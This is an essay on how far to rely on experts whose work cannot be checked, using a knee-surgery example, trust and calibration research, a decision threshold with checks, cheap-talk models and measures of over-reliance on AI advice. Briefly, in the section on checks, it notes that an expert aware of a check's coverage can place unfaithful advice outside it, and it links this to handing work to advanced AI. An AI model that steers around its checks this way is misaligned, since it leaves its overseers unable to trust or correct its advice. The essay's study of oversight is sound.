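# How Far to Rely on an Expert Whose Work You Cannot Check: Medicine and Advanced AI

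## Trust, reliance and the expert whose work cannot be judged

People rely on experts for work they cannot judge. A patient takes a surgeon's advice, a small firm takes its accountant's, and a growing number of people take the answers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in much the same way. Philosophers have long asked how far to rely on such experts, and economists, engineers and medical researchers have each worked on parts of the question. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where the client (the person relying on the expert, here the patient) usually knows far less than the expert.

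Suppose a woman's knee has hurt for several months, and she agrees to an operation that a surgeon advises. By the following summer the knee has stopped hurting, but she cannot tell whether the pain would have gone away without surgery. If the knee still hurt, she could not tell whether the operation had helped, since the knee might have got worse without it. Economists call a service like this a credence good. The buyer has to decide whether to have it, although she often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed it.

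### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness, calibration

In ordinary speech, "trust" and "rely on" mean nearly the same thing. Lee and See had to distinguish them in *Trust in automation* (2004) because they were reviewing research on why people rely too much on machines or refuse to use them. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

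People can also rely on an expert they do not trust. A patient who distrusts the only surgeon within reach may have the operation anyway. In her BBC Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observed, when discussing opinion polls, that where people have no choice, their actions are equally poor evidence of trust and of mistrust.

An expert's trustworthiness is how competent, honest and reliable the expert actually is at the task, whatever anyone believes. Calibration is the match between that trustworthiness and the client's trust or reliance. Over-reliance means relying on an expert more than the expert's quality warrants, and under-reliance means relying on the expert less than it warrants. Lee and See give an example of each from automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system run for 24 hours without intervening,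 and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

Lee and See add two further measures that matter for experts. Resolution is how finely the client's trust distinguishes better experts from worse ones. Suppose five surgeons give correct advice 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 per cent of the time, and a client estimates 79 per cent for each. The client is right on average but has no way to choose among them. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. O'Neill gives an example of trust specific to a function when she says that she might trust her GP with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Trust that is specific in time changes with conditions, so a client would rely on the same surgeon less at the end of a long night than on a quiet morning.

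A person's general tendency to trust is a separate matter. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which some participants used automation whose reliability stayed constant. Among them, those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. This is a single surprising result and deserves little weight, but it is consistent with research on trust between people. In one study, people inclined to trust were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy.

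Writers on AI have since adopted the same vocabulary. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* uses it to describe people who defer to a system's output despite having contrary evidence.

Lee and See show good calibration as a diagonal on a chart, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set how often the machine fails, so anyone can know how capable it is. The knee patient has no such measure of her surgeon's quality, and she cannot match her trust to it until she has some estimate.

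### Four reasons why performance stays hidden

The simplest reason a client cannot judge an expert's work is that the client lacks the expert's knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) wrote that he might suspect his doctor of incompetence, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm the suspicion or drop it. Good questions expose only a few obvious quacks. A patient without medical training can look at the scan of her knee and still be unable to tell whether her doctor read it correctly.

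A single outcome is also weak evidence of an expert's skill, because good decisions sometimes turn out badly and poor ones often turn out well. Suppose a good surgeon's patients do well nine times in ten and a mediocre surgeon's do well eight times in ten. If a patient thinks she is equally likely to have either surgeon, and she then does well, she should raise her estimate that she has the good one from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. A bad result is more informative, but should still leave her estimate at about 33 per cent.

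Many outcomes become known only years later. If a knee repair is going to fail after twelve years, the patient will consider it a success until then. By the time it fails, the surgeon may have retired or changed technique, and the failure no longer helps anyone decide whether to rely on that surgeon.

The fourth difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. This is the difficulty in the opening case, and it would remain even if the other three were solved. A patient with a surgeon's training and perfect records of her own recovery would still see only how her knee did under the choice she made, whether she had the operation or refused it. She could not compare that with how the same knee would have done under the other choice.

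These causes should be treated separately because they have different remedies. A client who lacks knowledge can consult another expert. Noise shrinks as cases accumulate, provided that someone is collecting them. When results come late, one can wait for them or find an early sign that predicts them. Learning what would have happened without the operation requires a comparison with similar patients who did not have it, ideally with patients assigned at random. Even then, one learns only whether the operation helps patients of that kind on average, not whether this patient needed hers. Apart from asking another surgeon, a patient acting alone can do almost none of this.

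### Why learning to judge is no way out

Hardwig argues that a client should not study a subject until she can check the expert's advice herself, at least as a general policy, though a conscientious client may feel that she should.

Hardwig starts from a layman who has not done the inquiry behind an expert's claim, could not do it, cannot assess the evidence it produced, and may not understand that evidence. He thinks the layman can still rationally believe the claim if he has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. The layman's reasons are about the expert. The patient may know that her surgeon trained for years and has examined many knees, which supports believing what the surgeon says but adds nothing to the medical case for operating. Someone in the chain of trust must still have the evidence for the claim itself.

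Nobody can think everything through for themselves instead, because there is too much to know and too little time. Hardwig grants that a talented person could escape dependence on any given expert, but says that someone who tried to escape it everywhere would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". In medicine, he says, the patient should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up a little. She can sensibly ask other doctors about the first one, but she then depends on them too. O'Neill similarly says that auditors, examiners and police all check on others, and that one can ask whether each of them is trustworthy.

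It seems hard to deny that dependence on experts is unavoidable overall. Hardwig's further claim that a layman "cannot rationally refuse to defer" to experts he acknowledges is less convincing. A surgeon who says "You should have this operation" is partly predicting what will happen to a knee and partly judging how much risk the relief is worth, and the surgeon has no special authority on the second matter. The claim also assumes that experts say what they believe.

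### Incompetence and motive

Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher who builds on Hardwig, takes up the question of sincerity in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*. He describes what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which one side's expertise means it knows far more than the other, and both sides know this. Their interests do not fully align, which gives the less informed side some reason not to trust the expert completely. His standard examples include doctors and patients, lawyers and clients, and mechanics and car owners. Nobody in these cases has to be lying. In one of his examples, a doctor would like the patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck. The doctor may be right, but the patient knows the doctor would like her to believe it either way.

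So the knee patient could have received bad advice for either of two reasons, and she would have no way to tell which. Her surgeon may have meant well but misread the scan. Or the surgeon may have read it correctly, seen that the case for surgery was weak, and recommended it anyway for the fee.

Incompetence and a financial motive to operate need different remedies. Training and feedback improve a surgeon who misreads scans, but they do not remove the incentive created by a fee per operation, and a better-trained surgeon with that incentive may simply be more persuasive. Paying a salary instead removes one reason to over-recommend surgery but does not correct the misreading. The two problems also require different evidence. An examination on set cases is good evidence of competence but poor evidence of motive, because it measures what a surgeon can do when someone is watching. A second opinion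 from a colleague in the same practice may catch a misread scan, but the colleague also earns fees and so has the same incentive to recommend surgery.

The pattern of an expert's mistakes can hint at whether they come from incompetence or self-interest. An incompetent surgeon tends to err in both directions, recommending some unnecessary operations and missing some necessary ones, while a self-interested surgeon tends to err in one. This is only a hint, because a surgeon who has spent a career operating may sincerely favour surgery.

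Researchers have long treated expertise and motive as separate grounds for trust. Lee and See's table of earlier accounts includes Hovland, Janis and Kelly (1953), who list expertise and the motive to lie. Lee and See sort all such grounds into performance (what the agent does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it does it). They cite research on close relationships which found that trust based on an understanding of motives is sturdier than trust based on a good record alone. It is unclear how well a finding about couples carries over to surgeons, but the reasoning behind it is sound enough, since knowing someone's motives gives some indication of how they will act in situations their record does not cover.

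### Placing trust well, and what trust involves

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), O'Neill argues that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and no one else. Public discussion usually assumes that trust has fallen and ought to rise, but she calls more trust "a stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. A client therefore has to judge whether an expert is trustworthy, and O'Neill names three things to look for: competence, honesty and reliability. Reliability is separate because competent and honest people can still be forgetful, and she has friends of that kind whom she would not trust to post a letter. Each of the three has to be judged for a particular task, since a teacher may be excellent at teaching children to read and a bad choice to drive the school minibus.

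To judge an expert, a client needs evidence she can use. In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill says that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, which means tracing a claim to its source and checking that source. She doubts that much formal audit provides this. Her example of good evidence is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to the customer, which it would be unlikely to do if the socks were bad. A surgeon cannot take back an operation, and the nearest equivalents would be publishing results that might embarrass her or inviting a second surgeon to look at the scan before anyone operates. A patient's signature on a consent form is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patient relies on the surgeon to explain what she is consenting to. O'Neill accepts this, and says that informed consent presupposes trust and cannot be its basis.

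Another tradition in philosophy holds that an account of this kind leaves out what is distinctive about trust. Philosophers in this tradition treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier argued in an influential 1986 paper that it is goodwill. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on her view you do not trust someone if you expect them to do what you are relying on them to do out of fear or by accident. Hawley requires a commitment instead of a particular motive. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and gives you the rest, you may rely on them, but they have made no commitment to feed you and so do not betray you on the day nothing is left over.

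Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, has the most to say about experts. On this account, a person is trustworthy towards another person in a given domain if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that the other person is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is hard to outweigh, though something graver could outweigh it. A doctor might treat a patient's dependence as such a reason out of goodwill, conscientiousness or professional pride, but not out of fear. A frightened person keeps careful track of what you expect only because she might be punished, and she stops when that risk disappears.

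Jones argues that self-interest fails in the same way. Russell Hardin had proposed that people are trustworthy when serving your interests also serves their own, typically because they want to keep the relationship going. Jones replies with Hardin's own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer lends regimental funds to the merchant Trifonov, and both men profit until the officer's posting ends. Trifonov then keeps the money and denies that there was any arrangement.

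Does the dispute matter to anyone except philosophers? For a single operation, perhaps not. If the surgeon's interests happen to favour the right advice on the day, the patient gets the right advice, and she has no practical reason to care why. (The dispute also bears on whether machines are the kind of thing one can trust at all, which is a separate matter from whether to rely on them.)

Penalties and rewards work where somebody can see what the expert did, but part of the expert's work is hidden. A hospital that has secured good behaviour purely through sanctions should expect it to decline in the part that nobody can inspect. On Jones's account, someone designing an arrangement that has to last therefore has two jobs beyond setting sanctions. The first is to build institutions that foster conscientiousness in the people who hold the roles. The second is to remove competing pressures, so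 that ordinary people, most of whom feel moved when someone depends on them, give that feeling enough weight. A fee for each operation is one such pressure, even when the surgeon is decent.

The dispute also bears on checking. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive having its roots inspected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, which no longer seems like trust. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car does seem compatible with trust. O'Neill would be less troubled by the loss of trust, since she holds that people with guarantees or proofs do not need it. A patient should probably side with her here, because if checking got every knee the right treatment, losing trust would matter little. But Baier's remark is about what counts as trust,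 and it leaves open the empirical question of whether experts do better or worse work when they know someone is checking them.

### Why this is a problem of design

For the woman in the consulting room on the day, the question of how far to rely on the surgeon is almost entirely one of belief. The surgeon's trustworthiness and the evidence about it are already fixed, and she has to choose a degree of reliance to match. She can choose reasonably and still come out badly, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, trust is sometimes justified when the person trusted turns out not to be trustworthy.

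But most of what puts her in this position can be changed. She can ask how many of these operations the surgeon does and how the patients fared. She can take the scan to someone who gains nothing from the answer. Her insurer can collect results from thousands of knee patients, which reduces much of the noise, and can change payments that reward surgery. A regulator can require comparisons with patients who did not have the operation. Guerrero asks which arrangements between people, or in institutions, would make it more appropriate to trust experts whose interests differ from ours.

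The client, or whoever acts for the client, can adjust four things: the evidence, the checks, the expert's incentives, and how far to rely on the expert given the other three. These interact. Better evidence can justify relying more on the same surgeon, and a change in how the surgeon earns money can justify giving the same recommendation more weight. Each adjustment also takes time or money, and a patient with a sore knee will spend less of either than a hospital would before buying ten thousand operations.

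## Working out how much reliance is warranted

Whether the knee patient should follow her surgeon's advice depends on how likely the surgeon is to be advising in her interest, how often such advice is right, how much harm bad advice would do, and what she would do without the surgeon. She can combine these in a short calculation to work out how sure of the surgeon she has to be before following the advice, though the calculation can't establish how good the surgeon is.

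### A threshold for deferring

An expert is faithful if they give the advice they think best for the client, and h is the probability that they do. A faithful expert is right with probability c, which is below 1 because honest surgeons misread scans too. An unfaithful expert might recommend an operation for the fee, or advise against one to hide an earlier mistake. Self-serving advice is sometimes correct, so an unfaithful expert is still right with probability u, but they also do extra damage D on average. Without the expert, the client is right with probability s using her fallback, which here might mean waiting to see how the knee does. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0, so a D of 5 means that the extra damage from unfaithful advice cancels, on average, the value of five right decisions.

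Deferring is worth hc + (1 − h)(u − D) on average, and the fallback is worth s. The two are equal when h is

h\* = (s − u + D) / (c − u + D).

If a faithful expert does better than the fallback, the client should defer when h is above h\* and use the fallback when h is below it.

Suppose c is 0.9, u is 0.3 and s is 0.6. If unfaithful advice does no extra damage, the threshold is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so the patient should follow a surgeon who is slightly more likely than not to be faithful. If D is 5, and the surgeon's skill and the patient's own judgement stay the same, the threshold rises to 5.3/5.6, or about 0.95.

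It may be easier to think about the highest chance of unfaithfulness the client can tolerate, which is 1 − h\*, or (c − s)/(c − u + D). The numerator is what a faithful expert adds to the fallback, here 0.3. When D is large, the denominator is close to D, so the tolerable chance is roughly the gain from good advice divided by the damage from bad advice. At a D of 50 it is about 0.6 per cent, and hardly any client has evidence good enough to tell a 0.6 per cent chance from a 2 per cent one. This difficulty is extreme for anyone deciding whether to hand important work to advanced AI, because D may be catastrophic.

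How much reliance is warranted also depends on the patient's fallback. With D at 5, the threshold for deferring is 0.89 for a patient whose own judgement is right only 30 per cent of the time, and 0.98 for one whose fallback is right 80 per cent of the time. Two patients can therefore be right to treat the same surgeon differently. The quality of a fallback varies with the condition too, since waiting is reasonable with a sore knee but dangerous with a burst appendix.

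### What a check is worth

Now suppose the patient can have the advice checked before she acts on it. The check catches 80 per cent of unfaithful advice, raises no false alarms and lowers the value of her outcome by 0.02. If the check flags the advice, she uses her fallback.

If a surgeon is faithful with probability 0.9 and D is still 5, deferring without the check is worth 0.34, which is 0.81 from the faithful advice minus 0.47 from the unfaithful advice. The fallback is worth 0.6, so the patient should refuse to defer. The check replaces most of the unfaithful advice with the fallback, which raises the value of deferring to about 0.74. The patient should then defer, even though the surgeon is no more faithful than before.

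If q is the share of unfaithful advice that the check catches and k is the loss from running it, the check adds (1 − h)q(s − u + D) − k. In the example, that is about 0.40. If D were zero and everything else stayed the same, the check would add 0.004 and be barely worth running. The table shows how the check moves the threshold for deferring.

| Extra damage D | h needed without the check | h needed with the check |
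|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.973 |

Real checks raise false alarms, but in this example false alarms do little harm. If the check wrongly rejected a tenth of the faithful advice, the value of deferring would fall from 0.74 to about 0.72. The check would have to reject more than half of the faithful advice before the patient did better on her own. The catch rate matters more. If the check caught only half of the unfaithful advice, deferring would be worth slightly less than the fallback. An expert who knows what the check covers may also be able to put unfaithful advice outside it, in which case a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would be too high.

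A client with many decisions to make would also have to choose how often to check, since checking every decision may take too much time or money.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is uncertainty about h. For a single decision, this uncertainty makes no difference to a client who cares only about the average result, because the value of deferring increases linearly with h. A patient who is certain that h is 0.9 should make the same choice as one who thinks it could be anything from 0.8 to 1, with an average of 0.9. The uncertainty matters when the client will decide many times or can learn something before deciding.

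Suppose one hospital knows from long experience that one in ten of its surgeons' recommendations is unfaithful, in no particular pattern. Another is about to hire an outside surgical firm, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the firm is always faithful and a 10 per cent chance that it never is. Both hospitals should put h at 0.9 and, with D at 5, value an unchecked recommendation at 0.34. Over ten thousand operations, the first hospital will end up close to 0.34 per operation, while the second will either gain 0.9 or lose 4.7 per operation.

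But the hospital hiring the firm can try to find out which kind of firm it has. If a pilot study could settle this, the hospital would use a faithful firm and otherwise keep to its fallback, averaging 0.87 per operation instead of 0.6. The study would therefore be worth up to 0.27 per operation. The hospital that already knows its h would gain nothing from studying it, but would still gain from checking individual recommendations.

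The estimate of h also has to be precise enough for the threshold to be useful. If a client needs 0.95 and puts h at 0.96, give or take 0.05, she learns mostly that she needs better evidence. She also has to estimate c and u, usually from indirect signs of competence.

Some of the other simplifications are less serious. A real patient can try physiotherapy for three months instead of choosing between surgery and nothing, and D will vary from case to case. The assumption that h stays fixed when the client starts checking matters more, because an expert who expects a check may behave differently.

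### What a biased expert can credibly convey

The threshold model also treats faithfulness as all or nothing, but most conflicts of interest are milder than that. A surgeon may want the patient to do well and still favour slightly more surgery than the patient would choose if she knew everything the surgeon knows. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, which started a large literature in economics, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an expert can convey by talk alone. Economists call this cheap talk, because the expert gives up nothing by sending a message and the client cannot verify it.

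*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) sets out the standard example, the uniform-quadratic case. For the knee, the right amount of treatment lies somewhere between 0 (leave it alone) and 1 (the most extensive surgery), with every point equally likely beforehand. Only the surgeon knows the right amount. The surgeon always prefers an amount higher by b, and the patient knows b. After hearing the surgeon, the patient chooses the treatment. Each then loses the square of the distance between that treatment and the amount they prefer.

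If the patient believed whatever number the surgeon gave, the surgeon would add b to it. The patient would expect this and subtract b, so the surgeon would add more, and exact numbers would stop carrying information. Vaguer statements can still be informative. With b at 0.1, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing) in which the surgeon says "mild" if the right amount is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The patient then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If a knee needs 0.2, the surgeon would like to give it 0.3. Saying "serious" would get it 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than the 0.15 it would get from "mild", so the surgeon truthfully says "mild".

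The surgeon's bias, b, limits how many different messages there can be. At the boundary between two messages the surgeon must be indifferent between them, which implies that each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. These must fit on a line of length 1 with room left for the lowest range, so the maximum number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more there is only one message, which conveys no information. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives cut-offs that allow three messages for any bias from 1/24 up to just under 1/12, so a client who knows the bias only roughly can still know how many distinctions to expect.

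The ranges are unequal, so a patient learns more from a surgeon who advises against surgery than from the same surgeon advising in favour of it. With b at 0.1, "mild" narrows the right amount to a range 0.3 wide, while "serious" leaves a range 0.7 wide.

The bias hurts the surgeon too. The patient's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. Blume and colleagues note that the expert's average loss exceeds the client's by b squared, so the surgeon's loss is 0.041. If the surgeon were bound to report every knee exactly, the patient would lose nothing and the surgeon only 0.01. Before anyone has seen the scan, both would prefer this arrangement, but a promise from the surgeon is not enough to secure it.

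In the example, a patient who lets the surgeon decide loses b squared, or 0.01, while one who listens sceptically and chooses for herself loses 0.031. In the uniform-quadratic case, delegating is better for every bias small enough for talk to be informative. More generally, Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the client's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the client worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This result is uncomfortable for medicine, because a patient's right to refuse treatment is a veto. But it concerns average outcomes when the client knows the bias. Patients seldom know how biased their surgeon is, and they most need to be able to refuse when the conflict is extreme.

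Later models show how much depends on the set-up. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn, and find cases in which asking for advice works better than delegating the decision. An expert with full authority investigates whatever serves the expert's own choice, while one who still has to persuade the client may have reason to learn things equally useful to both. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown. They identify an equilibrium in which the expert gets the same outcome as with full control. If medicine is like that, a patient who keeps the final say may have little influence over the decision.

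Even the cut-off at 0.25 depends on messages arriving intact. Blume and colleagues show that if some messages go astray at random, an expert with a bias of up to 0.5 can still convey some information. For smaller biases, the benefit of noise can be tiny. In their example with a bias of 0.1, a small amount of noise cuts the client's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

These models assume that lying itself carries no penalty, so they aren't evidence of how real surgeons talk. A surgeon who dislikes lying or fears exposure may convey much more information. But the models still give patients a reason to treat a fee-earning surgeon's recommendation as a rough signal, however precise it sounds.

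### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

A patient who knows how much information the advice contains still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Suppose she has read about knees and doubts that she needs the operation, but the surgeon, who judges such cases far better, is confident that she does. Linda Zagzebski extends Joseph Raz's account of political authority to belief. She argues that the surgeon's judgement should replace the patient's own reasons altogether, which philosophers call preemption.

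Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the argument for preemption rests on track records. If an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own evidence with its verdict risks making you less accurate. Suppose the surgeon judges nine knees in ten correctly and the patient six in ten, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 42 per cent of the time, and the surgeon will be right in about 86 per cent of those disagreements. If the patient always adopts the surgeon's view, she is right 90 per cent of the time. If she keeps her own view in half of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which half, she is right 75 per cent of the time.

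But a patient who weighed the two opinions correctly would also side with the surgeon in every one of those disagreements. If she weighs them well, she never does worse than if she had replaced her opinion with the surgeon's, and she does better when she knows something the surgeon has missed, such as that the scan on the screen shows her other knee. Jennifer Lackey defends a view of this kind, which treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to consider alongside one's other evidence. She objects that preemption would have people accept even an outrageous claim from an authority, because they have set aside the reasons that would show it to be outrageous. In this example, the patient would have to agree to surgery on her healthy knee.

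The patient needs her own beliefs about knees to recognise a recommendation as absurd, and an absurd recommendation is often the best available evidence that something is wrong with the surgeon. A defender of preemption can therefore only partly answer the objection by replying that the patient sets aside her reasons about the knee but keeps her reasons about the surgeon, which would still let her stop deferring if the surgeon is drunk.

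The main objection to weighing is that laypeople may be bad at it. Hardwig's layman cannot assess the expert's evidence, so he has little idea how much weight to give his own reasons against it. The surgeon has probably heard most of the patient's reasons before and already allowed for them, in which case a patient who weighs them again is counting them twice. If she overrates them, she will end up like the patient who was right 75 per cent of the time. Most patients hold no private information on most medical questions, and on those questions preemption is probably the safer habit.

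Lange considers AI systems that reliably outperform people in some domain. He thinks that replacing one's own reasons with such a system's output is riskier than replacing them with a human expert's judgment. A system with an excellent record may look infallible, so users assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Human experts sometimes show that they may be wrong by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and Lange holds that AI systems lack such signs. That is less true of chatbots that express doubt and write out their reasoning, though what they write may not show how they reached the answer. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output also has no other reasoning to replace it.

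Lange thinks the user should treat the system's output as one weighty reason among others. His practical rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. He accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, but thinks that narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

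This is closer to preemption than Lange suggests, since a user who finds none of the four problems simply defers. The exception for unconsidered reasons is also hard to apply because an opaque system does not show what it considered, a point Lange himself makes against preemption. A radiologist can find out whether the software received the patient's surgical history, but she usually cannot find out whether a faint shadow that worries her affected the result.

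Both sides of this dispute address what to believe, but the patient also has to decide what to do. In the threshold example with h at 0.9, the surgeon's advice is right 84 per cent of the time and the fallback 60 per cent, so a track-record argument favours believing the surgeon. Yet with D at 5, the patient should still not act on the advice without a check. Lange adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, which partly covers this because it requires the authority to be prepared to help. A record of right answers is only weak evidence that an authority meets that requirement.

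### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

The threshold gives the same answer for all of an expert's advice. A client who can tell the expert's good advice from the bad can do better by deferring selectively. Researchers who study how people use AI advice therefore need to measure two different failings, which the usual definitions don't distinguish. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that, in the traditional view, over-reliance is accepting an incorrect recommendation and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

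Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that these definitions judge people by hindsight and can lead to contradictions. For example, a person who does worse with an AI system than the system does alone seems to have relied on it too little. But when researchers apply the usual definitions to such experiments, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as relying too much.

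Their alternative covers only cases where the person's initial judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person follows the AI. They compare people's scores with a baseline, the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better. They also calculate a benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and always chooses the option with the higher expected score. The ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one, so anyone above it is over-relying and anyone below it is under-relying.

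In an invented example, a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 scans, and exactly one of them is right about each scan. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 clear scans but only 10 of the 40 blurred ones. Always following the AI gives 64 right answers, which is the baseline. Following the AI on the 60 clear scans and the doctor on the 40 blurred ones gives 84, which is the benchmark, so the appropriate reliance level is 60 per cent.

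Suppose the doctor in fact follows the AI on 80 of the scans and pays no attention to whether they are clear. She can expect about 58 right answers, 26 short of the benchmark. To explain the shortfall, Guo and colleagues would ask how well someone could do who also followed the AI 80 times but chose the best 80 scans for it. That person would get 74. So the doctor loses 10 answers by relying on the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 16 by relying on it in the wrong places, which they call discrimination loss. (They divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark so that they can compare different experiments.)

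The distinction affects what a hospital should do. Showing this doctor that the system does badly on blurred scans would help her far more than telling her to trust it less. On the traditional count, her problem looks like over-reliance, because she accepted about 29 wrong recommendations and rejected about 13 right ones. But if she cut her reliance to the ideal 60 per cent and still ignored how clear the scans were, her score would fall to about 53.

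Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, along with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the people were. Adding explanations to the advice did not improve people's performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

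In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was consistently better at it than they were. The experiment was poorly suited to showing whether people and AI can do better together, because even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only marginally from combining human and AI judgments. But it usefully showed that telling people how accurate the system was led to less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its prediction, while reliance loss was similar.

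Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who predicted before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away. In the reanalysis, predicting first brought reliance closer to the appropriate level but slightly increased discrimination loss, so it doesn't seem to have made people any better at telling when the AI was wrong.

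The reanalysis may set its benchmark too high. If every case is unique, as hotel reviews are, the main method in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer, so some of the "discrimination loss" may be errors that nobody could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues also tried a coarser method that errs in the other direction, and report that their conclusions held. The framework also assumes that the person picks one of two recommendations, whereas a doctor might choose a dose between the two.

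A more basic obstacle for the knee patient is that both losses can be calculated only by someone who eventually learns which answers were right and who recorded what the client thought before hearing the advice. A hospital could do this for scans that a later biopsy confirms or refutes, but not for an operation when no one knows whether it was necessary.

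## Judging an expert by indirect evidence

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide, without becoming an expert, which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Philosophers now call this version of Socrates' question the novice/expert problem.

Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can't check what two eyewitnesses say about it, but she can find out whether each was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five sources of similar evidence about experts: the arguments they make against each other, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He was partly replying to Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts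 blind. The knee patient can use all five without learning to read a scan, but a surgeon who wants her business can make most of them look more favorable than they are.

### When experts argue

Suppose a second surgeon recommends physiotherapy instead, and the patient hears the two surgeons argue about it. She can't judge what either says about cartilage, but Goldman thinks she may still notice that one of them answers every objection while the other never manages to. He treats this as an inconclusive sign that the surgeon who answers the objections knows more, and so is more likely to be right. He considers quick, smooth replies a weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses give them too.

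Grundmann, in the later *Experts*, doubts that performance in argument has substantial weight, because a quack may argue as well as a competent expert, or better. The patient would need to know about knees to pick out the good objections and count only those. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

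Levy is writing about public disputes such as the one over climate change, where some debaters are industry shills. Two surgeons in a consulting room have probably rehearsed their answers less. If one of them can't answer "What happens if I wait three months?", the patient has some reason to doubt that surgeon's advice. A good answer is weaker evidence in the surgeon's favor, because a surgeon who recommends operations all week has had plenty of practice giving it.

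### What a second opinion is worth

Patients rarely hear a debate, but many can get a second opinion. Its value as evidence depends on how the second surgeon reached it. Suppose the patient's question has a yes or no answer, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each surgeon is right 80 per cent of the time. If the surgeons judge independently, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time. So when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94 per cent.

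If the second surgeon repeats the first one's answer in half of all cases, both are right 72 per cent of the time and both are wrong 12 per cent of the time. When they agree, then, they are right only 86 per cent of the time. If the second surgeon always repeats the first, that figure is 80 per cent, and the patient learns nothing from the second consultation.

Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. A second expert's agreement is evidence only to the extent that they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The patient should multiply her odds that the first expert is right by the ratio of those two probabilities. For the independent surgeon, the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. For the surgeon who copies half the time, it is 90 to 60, or 1.5, and for the one who always copies, it is 1. Goldman points out that even an expert who does not slavishly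 follow another can add nothing. If the second surgeon agrees 80 per cent of the time whether or not the first is right, the ratio is still 1.

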